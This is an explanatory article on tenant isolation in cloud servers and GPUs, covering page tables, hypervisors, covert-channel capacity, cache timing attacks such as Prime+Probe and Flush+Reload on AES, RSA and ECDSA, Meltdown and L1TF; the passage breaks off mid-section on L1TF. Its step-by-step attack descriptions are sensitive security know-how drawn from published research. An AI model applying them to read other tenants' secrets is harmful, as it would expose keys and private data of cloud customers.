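# Side Channels, Rowhammer and Hypervisor Escapes on Shared Processors and AI Accelerators

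## Isolation between tenants and what they still share

Isolation, in computer security, means that people who use the same machine cannot read, alter or obstruct one another's work. Cloud computing depends on it because providers rent out parts of large servers to customers, called tenants, who may share a processor and memory chips with strangers. Providers promise that tenants cannot reach each other's data, and the hardware enforces this for direct access by checking every read and write against well-understood rules. Over the past two decades, researchers have nevertheless found ways around those rules, such as timing a shared cache or flipping bits in another tenant's memory. They did so first on ordinary processors and later on the graphics processing units (GPUs) that do much of the world's AI work.

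### Page tables and hypervisors

A running program is a process, and the operating system gives every process its own memory. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) describes simple hardware for doing this. A register in the processor holds the lowest address the program may use and the number of locations it may use from there. Extra circuitry checks that every memory reference falls within that range. Another bit records whether the processor is running a user program or the supervisor, the privileged core of the operating system, and only the supervisor may change the register. A user program can switch that bit to supervisor only through an instruction that hands control to the supervisor at the same time.

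Modern machines use a page table instead, which maps a program's addresses to physical memory and records what the program may do there. The textbook chapter *Paging* (Arpaci-Dusseau and Arpaci-Dusseau, 2019) gives a small example. A program has 64 bytes of memory in four 16-byte pages, and the machine has 128 bytes in eight frames of the same size. The operating system has put page 0 in frame 3, page 1 in frame 7, page 2 in frame 5 and page 3 in frame 2. Suppose the program reads address 21, which is 010101 in binary. The first two digits give the page, 1, and the last four give the byte within it, 5. The processor finds page 1 in frame 7 and reads physical address 7 × 16 + 5 = 117. Another process has its own table, so its address 21 maps to a different frame, and neither process can address the other's frames unless the operating system has entered the same frame in both tables.

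Each entry also has permission bits that record whether the entry is valid, whether the program may write to the page, and whether the page is reserved for the operating system. An access that breaks these rules triggers a fault, and the operating system will probably terminate the program.

With 32-bit addresses and 4-kilobyte pages, the page table for one process needs about a million entries, or 4 megabytes, so operating systems keep page tables in ordinary memory. The access rules are therefore stored in the same chips as the data they protect, and a bit flip in a page table entry can change a rule. Consulting the table also requires an extra memory read each time, which could slow a program by a factor of two or more. Processors avoid most of these reads by keeping recent translations in a small on-chip cache, the translation lookaside buffer.

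Virtual machines use the same arrangement with a second layer of address translation. A hypervisor is the software that divides one physical machine (the host) into several virtual ones (the guests). Each guest runs a complete operating system with its own page tables, but the "physical" addresses in those tables are not real ones. The hypervisor controls a second translation that maps them to locations in the host's memory. The Linux kernel documentation's *The x86 kvm shadow mmu* describes this process for KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, and states the security requirement that a guest must not be able to touch host memory that is not its own. Recent AMD and Intel processors carry out both translations in hardware.

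The processor's page tables don't restrict devices such as network cards and GPUs, which can read and write main memory directly. A guest with direct control of such a device could use it to access memory that belongs to another guest or to the hypervisor. The IOMMU prevents this by limiting which parts of main memory each device can reach. *Security Recommendations for Server-based Hypervisor Platforms* (Chandramouli, 2018), guidance from the US standards agency NIST, treats an IOMMU as mandatory wherever a guest has such a device to itself.

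Chandramouli is also unusually explicit about the trust assumptions behind the guidance. It treats everything inside a guest as hostile, along with any device driver that lacks a security certificate, but trusts the core of the hypervisor and the hardware. In one paragraph of the closing summary, Chandramouli acknowledges that attacks through processor caches, and more recently Spectre and Meltdown, limit how far anyone can trust the hardware. This exception covers most of the attacks on shared processors.

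### What the rules leave out

By the standard of correctness in KVM's documentation, a guest should not be able to tell that the hypervisor is emulating its memory hardware, "except for timing". Saltzer and Schroeder made much the same exception in 1975, when they wrote that virtual machines on one computer would be unaware of each other, "except that each runs more slowly than usual".

A processor's specification defines the result of an instruction but not how long it takes. The time depends on microarchitectural state, which is the contents of caches, predictors and similar parts that speed up programs. Page tables don't restrict who can observe this state.

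The best-known example is the cache, a small, fast memory that holds copies of recently used data. Tenants on different cores of one processor commonly share its largest cache, and tenants who take turns on a single core also share the smaller ones. Space is limited, so one tenant's data pushes out another's. *Time Protection* (Ge, Chothia and colleagues, 2018) describes how a tenant can detect this by timing its own reads, which are fast if its data is still in the cache and slow if another tenant's data has replaced it. The pattern of slow reads roughly shows which memory the other tenant used.

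Branch predictors also record which way recent decisions in a program went, so that the processor can start early on the instructions that probably come next. Unless something clears this record, it can persist after a switch from one tenant to another. The translation lookaside buffer also holds a record of recent activity that can persist this way. Two tenants' pages can also lie in adjacent rows of one memory chip, where page tables separate their addresses but do not isolate the rows electrically. *This is How You Lose the Transient Execution War* (2023) lists published attacks that extracted secrets through memory chips, translation buffers, two types of branch predictor, the timing of floating-point arithmetic and the timing of GPUs.

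Tenants also share software. The hypervisor and the drivers and emulated devices behind it handle requests from every guest on the host, so a flaw in that code weakens the isolation of every tenant. Chandramouli traces virtual machine escapes, in which code in a guest gains control of the hypervisor or host, to flaws in the hypervisor's design and to malicious or faulty drivers.

Careful engineering can make software isolation much stronger. The small operating-system kernel seL4 has machine-checked proofs that it enforces its access rules, but the proofs do not cover timing. In 2018, Ge and colleagues, who built their own work on seL4, described the separation of memory as a solved problem and separation in time as still unsolved.

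A GPU adds another set of shared parts. It has many compute units that work in parallel, a second-level cache that they all use, and memory separate from the host's. A driver on the host sends it work. If two tenants' programs run on one GPU at the same time, they may compete for any of these. *Dissecting the GPU Load/Store Unit and Exposing Its Security Risks* (2026) showed that two processes forbidden to communicate could signal each other through the circuitry that handles reads and writes inside each compute unit. This worked on three generations of NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs, the V100, A100 and H100.

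NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature (MIG) divides a GPU into hardware partitions, and a provider can isolate tenants further by giving each one a whole GPU. Even then, tenants on the same host share its memory subsystem. In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026), a program on one GPU sent messages to a program on another by copying data to the host's main memory in bursts. The receiver read the messages by timing its own memory traffic, which the bursts delayed.

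### The confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes the problem of preventing a service on a time-shared computer from leaking a customer's confidential data. The service is a program that belongs to someone else, and the customer hands it the data to process. Access rules can stop the service from reading the customer's other files, but they do not obviously stop it from passing on the data it legitimately holds. The customer will probably never know about a leak because, unlike a wrong answer, it leaves no evidence.

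The note lists ways the service could leak information to its owner, from the obvious to the obscure. The service could write a file into its owner's directory or send its owner a message. It could encode information in the bill, which its owner has to see; a strict format for bills cuts this to a few bits or tens of bits, but not easily to zero. It could also use file locks. If the system refuses to open a file for reading while another program has it open for writing, the service can hold a file open for writing or leave it closed, and its owner learns one bit by trying to read it. With three files, two of them serving as clocks, the service can send a steady stream of bits. It could also vary how heavily it loads the machine, and any program that monitors its own speed would receive the signal. Lampson used the term covert channel only for this last kind of path, which is "not intended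 for information transfer at all".

Forbidding a confined program to call any other program would certainly be enough to confine it, but Lampson rejected this rule as impractical because it rules out even calls to the operating system. Lampson instead proposed letting the customer decide what the program feeds into each channel. The supervisor would enforce that choice, if necessary by slowing the program down or generating pointless disk traffic. Because this could use a lot of resources, Lampson added a less demanding option for customers who can tolerate some leakage, which is to limit how much a channel can carry. The scheme requires someone to list every channel and block each one, and Lampson admitted that there was unlikely to be a rigorous way to find them all in any even moderately complex system.

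Saltzer and Schroeder turned the same worry into a design rule, the principle of least common mechanism. Designers should minimize the mechanisms that several users share and all of them depend on. Every shared mechanism is a possible path for information between users. A mechanism that serves everyone also has to satisfy everyone, which is presumably harder than satisfying one or two users. So if a new function could go in either the supervisor or a library, the designer should choose the library, because users who distrust the function can then substitute another.

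They offered the principle as a warning rather than a law, and public clouds deliberately break it. Ge and colleagues point out that a cloud's business is to get the most out of each machine, and conclude that banning guests from sharing processors is out of the question. The principle is still useful as a checklist. Each part that two tenants share needs its own argument that nothing leaks through it, and an argument about page tables covers only the parts that page tables control.

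### Side channels, covert channels and their capacity

In current usage, a covert channel lets two cooperating parties, a sender and a receiver, communicate through an effect such as timing when they are forbidden to communicate. A side channel uses the same kind of effect without the victim's cooperation, so the attacker has to cope with the victim's timing and with noise. Ge and colleagues therefore treat a covert channel as the worst case for how fast a given mechanism can leak information.

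Covert channels can matter in a public cloud, although Ge and colleagues set them aside in their cloud scenario because two tenants who want to conspire can use the internet. A tenant may be running untrusted code with the network cut off, which is Lampson's confinement problem. An ingenious attacker may also turn a covert channel into a side channel. Spectre itself contains a covert channel, with the victim's own code as the sender.

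Researchers also use covert channels to measure how much data a shared component can carry. *SLAC* (2026) studies a cache that the main processor and the GPU share on Apple's chips, and it measured how much data cooperating programs could pass through the cache before testing attacks on unsuspecting ones. To send a 1, a function on the GPU filled all 16 places in one section of the cache, and a program on the main processor then found its own data gone from that section. More than 99% of bits arrived correctly. A noisier variant reached the same accuracy only by using four sections for each bit.

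That trade between speed and reliability has an exact form. Suppose a channel carries R symbols per second, each a 0 or a 1, and each symbol arrives wrong with probability p, independently of the others and equally often for both values. Its capacity, the highest rate at which error-free communication is possible in principle, is

C = R(1 − H(p)), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

H(p) is the fraction of each received bit lost to noise. At 1,000 bits per second with 10% errors, H(0.1) = 0.1 × 3.322 + 0.9 × 0.152 ≈ 0.469, and C ≈ 1,000 × 0.531, or about 531 bits per second. This is less than the 900 bits that arrive correctly because the receiver doesn't know which bits are wrong, so the sender has to use much of the channel for redundancy. With 1% errors the same channel carries about 919 bits per second, and with 40% it carries 29. Capacity reaches zero only at 50% errors, when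 the output is pure guesswork, so adding noise to a shared machine slows a leak but doesn't necessarily stop it. This is why Lampson could say that the right encoding gets information through however small the effect is, provided it is not nil.

The formula also shows when a faster channel is little or no improvement. The cross-GPU channel had an error rate of 0.5% at 50 bits per second and about 9% at 100, so doubling the speed raised its capacity only from roughly 48 to 56 bits per second. *Understanding and Mitigating Covert Channel and Side Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) describes a channel through a protective feature of memory chips that lost capacity as its raw rate rose. With three signal levels, it sent 61.7 kilobits per second with 4% errors, for a capacity of 46.7 kilobits per second. With four levels, it sent 76.8 kilobits per second with 29% errors, and its capacity fell to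 10.1.

Whether a channel's capacity is dangerous depends on the size of the secret. The cross-GPU channel delivered 512 random bits without error at 20 bits per second. At that speed, leaking a 128-bit encryption key would take under seven seconds, while leaking a large AI model's weights would take thousands of years.

### How isolation fails

Saltzer and Schroeder sorted security violations into unauthorised release of information, unauthorised modification, and denial of use. In clouds, denial of use happens when one guest takes too much of the host's memory or processor time, and operators can contain it by limiting both. Attacks on secrecy and integrity need to be divided further because they defeat different isolation mechanisms.

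A tenant may infer a neighbour's data without breaking any access rule. The attacker reads only its own memory, times its own work, and deduces from the delays what the victim was doing. Cache timing is the classic case, and GPUs have their own versions. Saltzer and Schroeder already counted deduction from patterns of use as a form of information release, which they called traffic analysis.

A neighbouring tenant might also read memory that it isn't allowed to access. Meltdown and Spectre do this by exploiting work that the processor performs ahead of time and then discards. A much simpler leak occurs when an accelerator's memory passes to a new tenant with the previous tenant's data still in it.

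A neighbouring tenant may also change data. In Rowhammer, a program activates rows of a memory chip so often that bits flip in nearby rows, which the program has no permission to write. If a flipped bit belongs to a page table, the attacker may be able to read and write much more memory.

In the worst case, a neighbouring tenant takes control of the host, usually through a bug in the hypervisor or a driver. The attacker then controls the software that keeps guests isolated and can attack every other guest on the machine.

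## Cache timing between cloud customers

By timing cache accesses, an attacker can learn enough about a neighbour's memory use to work out a secret key. Researchers demonstrated such attacks on ordinary computers in 2006 and in a working commercial cloud in 2024. The attacks rely on how a cache decides which data to keep.

### Sets, ways, hits and misses

A cache copies memory in fixed-size blocks called lines, typically 64 bytes long. A read is a hit if the line is already in the cache. Otherwise it is a miss, and the processor fetches the line from main memory. Yarom and Falkner (2014), in *FLUSH+RELOAD*, timed hits and misses on a desktop processor. Reads from the fastest cache took 44 processor cycles, including the overhead of measuring, and over 98% of reads from memory took between 270 and 290 cycles.

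Searching the whole cache on every read would take too long, so each line can go in only a few places. The cache consists of S sets, and each set has room for W lines, in places called ways. If lines are B bytes long, the line that contains address a can go only in set

⌊a/B⌋ mod S.

When a set is full, the processor evicts one of its lines to make room for a new one, usually a line that has gone unused for a while. Addresses S × B bytes apart compete for the same set, even if they belong to different tenants.

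### Prime+Probe on a small cache

This example uses an invented cache with four sets, two ways and 16-byte lines, so it holds 128 bytes. The victim's program has a secret key k between 0 and 63 and a table of 64 one-byte entries. For each input p it looks up entry p ⊕ k, where ⊕ gives a 1 wherever the binary digits of two numbers differ. The table fills four lines. Entries 0 to 15 go in set 0, 16 to 31 in set 1, 32 to 47 in set 2 and 48 to 63 in set 3.

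Suppose k is 37, or 100101 in binary, and the attacker knows that p is 0. The attacker first reads eight lines of its own, A0 to A7, which fill the cache. This is the "prime" step. The victim then looks up entry 37, and the processor evicts one of the attacker's lines from set 2 to make room. Finally, the attacker reads its eight lines again and times them, which is the "probe". If a hit takes 40 cycles and a miss 280, the result looks like this:

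| Set | After the prime | After the victim's lookup | Probe time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A0, A4 | A0, A4 | 80 cycles |
| 1 | A1, A5 | A1, A5 | 80 cycles |
| 2 | A2, A6 | A6, victim's line | 320 cycles |
| 3 | A3, A7 | A3, A7 | 80 cycles |

Set 2 is slow, so the victim read an entry between 32 and 47. In binary those are the numbers that start with 10. Since p was 0, the key also starts with 10, which leaves 16 possible keys out of 64.

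A different input reveals the same two digits of the key and no others. With p = 20 (010100), the victim reads entry 49 (110001) and set 3 is slow. The entry starts with 11 and the input with 01, so the key starts with 10. The last four digits of the entry number only pick an entry within a line, and the attacker can't tell entries in the same line apart.

### Recovering an AES key

AES is a standard cipher that encrypts data 16 bytes at a time, in ten rounds if the key is 128 bits long. Osvik, Shamir and Tromer attacked it through the cache in *Cache Attacks and Countermeasures* (2006). Fast software versions of AES used lookup tables with 256 entries of four bytes, so a 64-byte cache line held 16 entries. In the first round, each table index is a byte of the input combined with a byte of the key, as in the small example. The cache therefore reveals the top four bits of each key byte, or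 half the key.

Real measurements are less tidy because one encryption reads each main table 36 times. A line that the victim touched proves little, since any of those reads could have touched it. An untouched line is more useful, because it rules out every key guess under which the first round would have read it. Tromer, Osvik and Shamir (2009) give the arithmetic in the longer version of the paper, *Efficient Cache Attacks on AES, and Countermeasures*. If a guess is wrong, the chance that the other 35 reads all avoid a given line is

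(1 − 16/256)³⁵ ≈ 0.104.

About one relevant measurement in ten therefore exposes a wrong guess, and a few dozen are enough to identify the right one. The remaining 64 bits of the key have too many possible values to try them all, but the second round mixes key bytes together, so the unknown lower bits also affect which cache lines the victim reads. The attacker can test those bits in groups of 16, with 65,536 possibilities in each group.

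On an Athlon 64 processor, Prime+Probe recovered a full key from the OpenSSL encryption library after 300 encryptions when the attacker knew where the tables lay in memory, and after 8,000 when the attacker didn't. Against Linux's disk encryption, it needed 800 writes to a file, 65 milliseconds of measurement and three seconds of analysis. A rival method that timed whole encryptions produced no signal in the same setting after ten hours. Prime+Probe works better because the attacker times its own simple reads rather than a complicated service. For the same reason, adding random delays to the encryption doesn't stop it.

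In these experiments, the attacker's program ran on the victim's processor from the start. Cloud customers don't normally choose who they share a processor with, so an attacker in the cloud must first find a way to run a program on the same processor as the victim.

### Finding the victim's machine

Ristenpart, Tromer and colleagues studied this problem on Amazon's EC2 service in *Hey, You, Get Off of My Cloud* (2009). They rented virtual machines of every size in every zone of its US region and found that a machine's internal network address largely revealed its zone and size. They could then look up a target's address and rent a machine of the same size in the same zone.

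Network routes also indicated whether two virtual machines shared a host. The researchers checked this on 31 pairs of their own machines that the network test had identified as sharing one. Each machine sent its partner a five-bit message by slowing down a shared hard disk. Of the 62 messages, 60 arrived intact and the other two each had one wrong bit.

Over 18 days, researchers who rented machines without regard to timing made 1,785 attempts and shared a host with 141 of 1,686 public web servers, or 8.4%. Waiting for the target to start worked much better, because Amazon tended to put machines launched around the same time on the same hosts. When the researchers launched 20 machines within five minutes of a target of their own, they shared a host with it in 12 of 30 trials. Waiting up to two days made little difference. At ten cents an hour for each machine, a round of 20 cost about two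 dollars.

"Hey, You, Get Off of My Cloud" (2009) showed that a cloud customer could measure how heavily others on the same host used the cache. The researchers sent a web server on their host 0, 50, 100 or 200 requests a minute, and the average time to probe the cache rose with the traffic. On a local machine set up to resemble EC2, they also timed a neighbour's keystrokes to within about 13 milliseconds and missed only 5% of them. The gaps between keystrokes can help an attacker guess a password.

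The researchers did not extract an encryption key, however. EC2 moved virtual machines between processor cores, and other customers' work added noise. The keystroke method worked only while the attacker and victim took turns on the same core, which would happen about a quarter of the time if EC2 assigned cores at random.

### Attacks from another core

Cloud providers generally don't run different tenants on the same core at the same time. An attacker on a different core from the victim must use the last-level cache, a large cache that all the cores share. Reading it takes roughly ten times as long as reading a core's fastest cache.

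Yarom and Falkner used shared memory pages to reach the victim through this cache. Some hypervisors save memory by finding identical pages in different virtual machines, such as pages from the same software library, and keeping only one copy. Both tenants then use the same physical page, and therefore the same cache lines, until one tries to change the page. The system then gives that tenant a private copy, so neither can tamper with the other's data.

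In Flush+Reload, the attacker removes a shared line from every cache with a flush instruction, waits briefly, and then times a read of the same line. A fast read means that the victim used the line in the meantime, whereas in Prime+Probe a slow read reveals the victim's activity. Flush+Reload is more precise because it identifies a single line, while a slow Prime+Probe read could be caused by any line that maps to the set. Teaching slides from TU Graz (2025) contrast this precision with the method's two requirements: the flush instruction, which JavaScript programs can't use, and shared memory.

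Yarom and Falkner attacked GnuPG, a widely used encryption program, as it ran the RSA cipher. RSA raises a number to a secret power. To do this, GnuPG went through the binary digits of the exponent one at a time. It squared its running result for every digit, and if the digit was 1, it then multiplied the result by the original number. For an exponent of 13, or 1101 in binary, the sequence is square, multiply, square, multiply, square, square, multiply. An attacker who watched the cache lines that held the code for these operations could read off the exponent.

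The attack recovered an average of 98.7% of the key bits from a single signature or decryption when both programs ran under one operating system, and 96.7% when they ran in separate virtual machines. The tests ran on otherwise idle laboratory machines.

The simplest defence is to stop sharing pages between tenants. Virtualization vendors already advised this when Liu, Yarom and colleagues published *Last-Level Cache Side-Channel Attacks are Practical* in 2015, and they knew of no infrastructure cloud that ignored the advice. Tenants can still share file data in other ways. *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026) deals with leaks across containers and virtual machines through the page cache, the ordinary memory where the operating system keeps recently read file data.

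Liu and colleagues adapted Prime+Probe to the last-level cache, so their attack didn't need shared pages. This cache is too large to fill and check quickly, so they had to find the few sets that mattered. The attacker doesn't know which of its own addresses compete for which set, because the set depends on physical addresses that the hypervisor hides. Intel processors also spread lines over several slices of the cache using an undisclosed formula. The researchers found groups of competing lines, called eviction sets, by testing which combinations of their own lines pushed out another.

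They then watched one cache set at a time for the timing pattern of GnuPG's squaring code, this time with the ElGamal cipher. In the right set, activity came in short bursts. The pause before the next burst was nearly three times as long if the key digit was 1, because the program also did a multiplication. Finding this set took about 120 decryptions on a desktop and 240 on a server, after which they could read the digits from the timings.

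They also measured the cache as a covert channel between virtual machines. On the desktop it carried 1.2 megabits per second with 22% errors, and on the server 600 kilobits per second with under 1%. By the formula C = R(1 − H(p)), the server channel has almost twice the capacity of the desktop channel, at least 550 kilobits per second compared with about 290. These capacities are approximate because the formula doesn't account for lost or extra bits, which made up some of the errors. Either channel could carry a 128-bit key in well under a millisecond.

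### Noise and placement in a working cloud

Liu and colleagues also ran their tests in a laboratory. A common objection is that a real cloud is too noisy for such attacks, and that virtual machines or containers come and go too quickly. Amazon took this view in a security document that ruled out last-level Prime+Probe as impractical, according to Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues (2024). Their paper, *Last-Level Cache Side-Channel Attacks Are Feasible in the Modern Public Cloud*, tests the objection on Google Cloud Run, which runs customers' programs in short-lived containers.

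The objection had a sound basis. On Cloud Run, background activity touched a typical cache set 11.5 times per millisecond, about 40 times as often as on a quiet laboratory machine. It was no quieter between 3 and 5 in the morning. One older method for building an eviction set needed 4.6 milliseconds to find its first conflicting address, and in that time other programs would touch the set about 53 times. Existing methods that had succeeded at least 97% of the time in the laboratory succeeded between 3% and 56% of the time on Cloud Run. Covering the processors' 57,344 sets would have taken the best of these methods 14.6 hours, but Cloud Run ends a session after an hour at most.

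Zhao and colleagues therefore made each stage faster, which also left less time for noise to interfere. Two addresses that don't compete for a set in a core's own second-level cache can't compete for one in the last-level cache either, so a quick check of the second-level cache ruled out about fifteen-sixteenths of the candidates. With this filter and a better search method, they covered the whole last-level cache in 2.4 minutes.

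The researchers also changed how they recognised the victim. In a tenth of a millisecond, they recorded 50 accesses to the set they wanted and 48 to an unrelated one, so they could not tell the two apart by counting accesses. But the victim's program ran in a loop and accessed its set about every 4,850 cycles, which is a frequency of 0.41 megahertz at two billion cycles per second. A frequency analysis showed a clear peak there for the victim's set and no such peak for the unrelated one.

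The victim signed messages with ECDSA, a signature scheme that uses a fresh secret number, called a nonce, for each signature. An attacker who learns enough bits of several nonces can calculate the private signing key. Zhao and colleagues tried the attack on 52 pairs of containers that shared a host, and found a signal in 47. From those, they recovered a median of 81% of the nonce bits, and 3% of the recovered bits were wrong. The attack took 19 seconds on average.

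Noise makes the attack harder but doesn't prevent it. A program that answers requests with the same key can give an attacker many chances to measure it, and an attacker who needs only part of each nonce can miss some bits and still succeed. But the researchers controlled both the victim and the attacker, and they chose a vulnerable version of OpenSSL that was already out of date. They expect the method to work on similar Intel servers at Amazon and Microsoft, but they didn't test it there.

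The 19 seconds don't include the time needed to find the victim's host. For that, Zhao and colleagues relied on their earlier work, in which they placed containers on the same hosts as a large share of a target's containers on Cloud Run. Ristenpart and colleagues' 40% figure applies to Amazon's placement rules in 2008 and 2009, and providers can change such rules. Random placement makes it harder to reach a particular customer, but it offers less protection if the target runs copies on many hosts or if the attacker will accept any victim.

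Some newer services also put tenants closer together. Cloudflare Workers, for example, runs thousands of customers' scripts inside a single process. In *Remote-Timer-as-a-Service* (2026), Schwarzl, Xiao and colleagues placed an attacking script in the same process as a victim script of their own and stole a login token from it at up to 12 bits per second, with 99.16% accuracy. Their Spectre attack used the cache only to carry the data out, but it had to overcome the same obstacles of placement and noise. Cloudflare had frozen and coarsened the clocks available to scripts, so the researchers magnified the timing differences and measured them with a clock outside the script. Cloudflare has since strengthened the isolation between scripts and found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw.

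*From Hypervisor to Container* (2026), a review of cloud security, still treats cache attacks as a particular worry for shared public clouds. The experiments support this view for programs whose memory accesses depend on a secret. Whether a cache attack can recover a key therefore depends heavily on how the victim's software is written.

### Constant-time code

Constant-time code runs the same instructions and reads the same addresses whatever the secret is. Another customer on the same machine can still time the cache, but will see the same pattern for every key.

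In the small example, the victim could read all 64 table entries on every lookup and keep only the one it needs. It would compute a mask for each entry, with all 1s for the right entry and all 0s for the others. It would then combine each entry with its mask, which leaves the right entry unchanged and turns the others into zeros, and add up the results. Every lookup would touch all four sets, but it would take 64 reads instead of one. A program can replace a choice between two calculations in the same way, by doing both and using a mask to keep one result.

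The term "constant-time" is slightly misleading because code can leak secrets even if its running time never varies. The ECDSA code on Cloud Run performed the same sequence of operations whether a nonce bit was 0 or 1, so its total running time did not depend on the bit. But the instructions for the two cases lay in different cache lines, and the attacker could infer the bit by seeing which lines the program fetched.

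GnuPG's developers ran into a similar problem. After Flush+Reload, they used one routine for both squaring and multiplying, so that an attacker could no longer tell the two operations apart by which code ran. Liu and colleagues then attacked the new version through its data. To save work, the program calculated eight multipliers in advance and looked up the one it needed. Each multiplier occupied its own six or seven cache lines. Knowing which multiplier the program used, and when, was enough to reconstruct the exponent.

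Constant-time programming suits cryptography because cryptographic secrets are short and the calculations follow a fixed sequence of steps. A loop over a 571-bit nonce can run 571 times whatever the nonce's value, and reading a small table in full takes little time. Specialists can also write the constant-time code once, in a library that many programs use.

Tromer and colleagues pointed out that AES without lookup tables would be immune to their attack but slow, and that the speed of the table version had been a major reason for choosing AES as the standard. Processor makers have since added instructions that carry out AES rounds without tables, which removes the leak and most of the slowdown.

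In most other software, the steps and memory accesses depend on the data. A database with a million records would have to read all of them for every query to hide which one it looked up. A search that normally stops when it finds a match would have to continue to the end, and a program that handles files of different sizes would have to process each one as if it were the largest.

Using constant-time cryptography everywhere would not hide how busy a cloud provider's customers are. Ristenpart and colleagues estimated a web server's traffic from its total cache use, without looking at any key. To hide its traffic, the server would have to do as much work when idle as at its peak, or the operating system would have to give each tenant separate cache sets.

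## Meltdown, L1TF and forbidden memory

An attacker can use cache timing to learn which memory a victim used, but constant-time code can make that pattern useless. In 2018, researchers disclosed two flaws in Intel processors that exposed the contents of memory, which careful programming by the victim could not prevent. Meltdown let an ordinary program read the memory of the kernel, the privileged core of the operating system. L1 Terminal Fault (L1TF) let a virtual machine read data that belonged to the hypervisor or to other virtual machines. Cloud providers responded to both within months, but in 2025 researchers used L1TF to extract a web server's private key from another virtual machine on Google Cloud.

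### Work that the processor discards

A read from main memory takes hundreds of cycles, and a processor that waited for each one would often sit idle. Modern processors therefore execute instructions out of order, starting any instruction whose inputs are ready even if earlier ones haven't finished. The results stay in temporary storage until the processor commits them in the program's original order, a step called retirement. The program then gets the same results as if its instructions had run one at a time.

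A processor sometimes runs instructions that it should not have run. An earlier instruction may have caused a fault, or the processor may have mispredicted a branch. The processor then discards the results of everything after that point. Running these discarded instructions is called transient execution. It leaves no trace in registers or memory, but any lines it fetched stay in the cache.

*Meltdown* (Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues, 2018) showed this with a short test program that deliberately caused a fault. The next instruction, which should never have run, read from one of an array's 256 pages, selected by a value in the program that was set to 84. When the researchers timed a read from every page, only the read from page 84 was fast, because the processor had run the instruction far enough to fetch data from that page into the cache.

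This leaks nothing new, because the program already had the number 84. It becomes an attack if the number comes from memory that the program isn't allowed to read.

### How Meltdown read the kernel's memory

Before Meltdown, the major operating systems mapped the kernel's memory in every process's page table. This made switching into the kernel fast, because the processor could keep using the same table. A permission bit in each entry reserved those pages for the kernel. Linux and Apple's OS X also mapped the machine's entire physical memory in the kernel's part of the table, because the kernel sometimes works on other programs' pages. On those systems, every process therefore had a valid translation for every byte of physical memory, and only the permission bit kept the process from reading it.

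When a program tried to read a kernel address, an affected processor behaved as follows:

1. It translated the address and found that the page was reserved for the kernel. It would raise a fault, but only when the read retired.
2. In the meantime it fetched the byte and passed it to later instructions that were waiting for it.
3. One of those instructions used the byte to choose a page of the attacker's own array, and read from that page. This brought a line of the page into the cache.
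4. The original read reached retirement. The processor raised the fault and discarded the byte, along with everything calculated from it.
5. The line from the array was still in the cache, and the attacker could find it by timing.

The page table correctly reserved the page for the kernel, the processor raised the required fault, and the program never officially received the byte. But the fault came too late to prevent the change in the cache.

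Lipp and colleagues describe the flaw as a race between fetching the data and checking the permission. If the attacker loses the race, the later instructions receive a zero instead of the secret. The attack therefore tries again whenever it gets a zero, and accepts zero as the true value only if the retries produce no other value.

A fault normally ends the program, so the attacker has to handle the fault or avoid raising it. In tests, a program that caught the fault and carried on read 123 kilobytes per second, with 0.03% errors. Using an Intel feature that undoes a group of instructions after an error without raising a fault increased the speed to 503 kilobytes per second, with 0.02% errors. At that speed, a 2,048-bit key takes half a millisecond to read, and 16 gigabytes of memory take about nine hours.

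### Which boundaries fell

The attack worked on seven Intel laptop and desktop processors, on Linux versions from 2.6.32 to 4.13 and on an up-to-date copy of Windows 10. Windows mapped most of physical memory in the kernel. On one Linux machine, the researchers recovered passwords from Firefox's password manager.

Linux could already place the kernel's memory map at a random address to make it harder to find, but it randomized only 40 bits of the address. On a machine with 8 gigabytes (2³³ bytes) of memory, an attacker can search in steps of 8 gigabytes and find the map in at most 2⁴⁰ / 2³³ = 128 attempts.

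Lipp and colleagues couldn't read kernel memory on AMD or Arm processors, although their test with the array worked on both. They thought a faster version of the attack might succeed.

Meltdown crossed the boundary between a process and the kernel, so the danger to cloud customers depended on whether they shared a kernel. Containers on the same host share the host's kernel, which maps all their memory, even though each container looks like a separate machine to the programs inside it. Meltdown worked inside containers without restriction, and the researchers used it to read data from a second user's container, which they also controlled. They considered this especially serious for cheaper hosting companies that separate customers only by containers.

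Meltdown also exposed some virtual machines. In the Xen hypervisor's paravirtualised mode, the guest runs an operating system adapted to cooperate with the hypervisor, and the hypervisor's memory is mapped in the guest's address space. A guest could use Meltdown to read that memory and, through it, the memory of other guests.

In an ordinary hardware-virtualised guest, a program could use Meltdown to read the guest's kernel memory, and with it everything else in that guest, but could not read memory outside it. Such a guest has its own kernel, and its page tables contain no translation for the hypervisor's memory or a neighbour's. The researchers also ran Meltdown on virtual machines at Amazon and DigitalOcean, where they avoided any address that might hold another customer's data.

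### Separate page tables for the kernel

The fix for Meltdown existed before anyone published the attack. Researchers had designed KAISER, a change to Linux, to stop programs from using timing to find the kernel's randomized address. KAISER removes nearly all of the kernel from the page table that the processor uses while an ordinary program runs, so Meltdown has no address translation for the removed memory. Lipp and colleagues found in tests that KAISER stopped the attack. Linux adopted it as kernel page-table isolation, and Microsoft and Apple made similar changes to their operating systems.

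A few kilobytes of kernel memory have to stay in the program's page table, because Intel processors cannot enter the kernel without them. They hold no passwords or keys, but they may hold pointers that reveal where the rest of the kernel is.

The isolation slows every call to the kernel, because the processor has to switch page tables on entry and again on exit. *A New Doctrine for Hardware Security* (2020) explains that operating systems had mapped the kernel into every address space so that its translations could stay in the translation lookaside buffer across page-table switches. Programs that constantly read files or send network messages are slowed more often than programs that mostly calculate.

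Lipp and colleagues also considered changes to the hardware. Turning off out-of-order execution would stop the attack but severely slow the processor. Checking permission before every fetch would delay every read. They preferred to reserve the upper half of all addresses for the kernel, so that the processor could recognise a forbidden address without consulting the page table. They expected this to slow the processor very little, but they did not build it.

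### How L1TF reached across virtual machines

Intel found L1TF while investigating a related attack called Foreshadow. Weisse, Van Bulck and colleagues (2018) say in *Foreshadow-NG* that they discovered Foreshadow in January 2018 as an attack on SGX, Intel's technology for protecting a program from the rest of the machine. Intel then analysed the attack and found two closely related variants, one of which threatened virtual machines.

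If a page table entry marks its page as absent from memory, the processor should stop translating and raise a fault. Affected Intel processors did stop, but they also used the physical address left in the entry to look for data in the core's first-level (L1) data cache. They passed any data they found to later instructions until the fault took effect. The attacker could then recover the data as in Meltdown.

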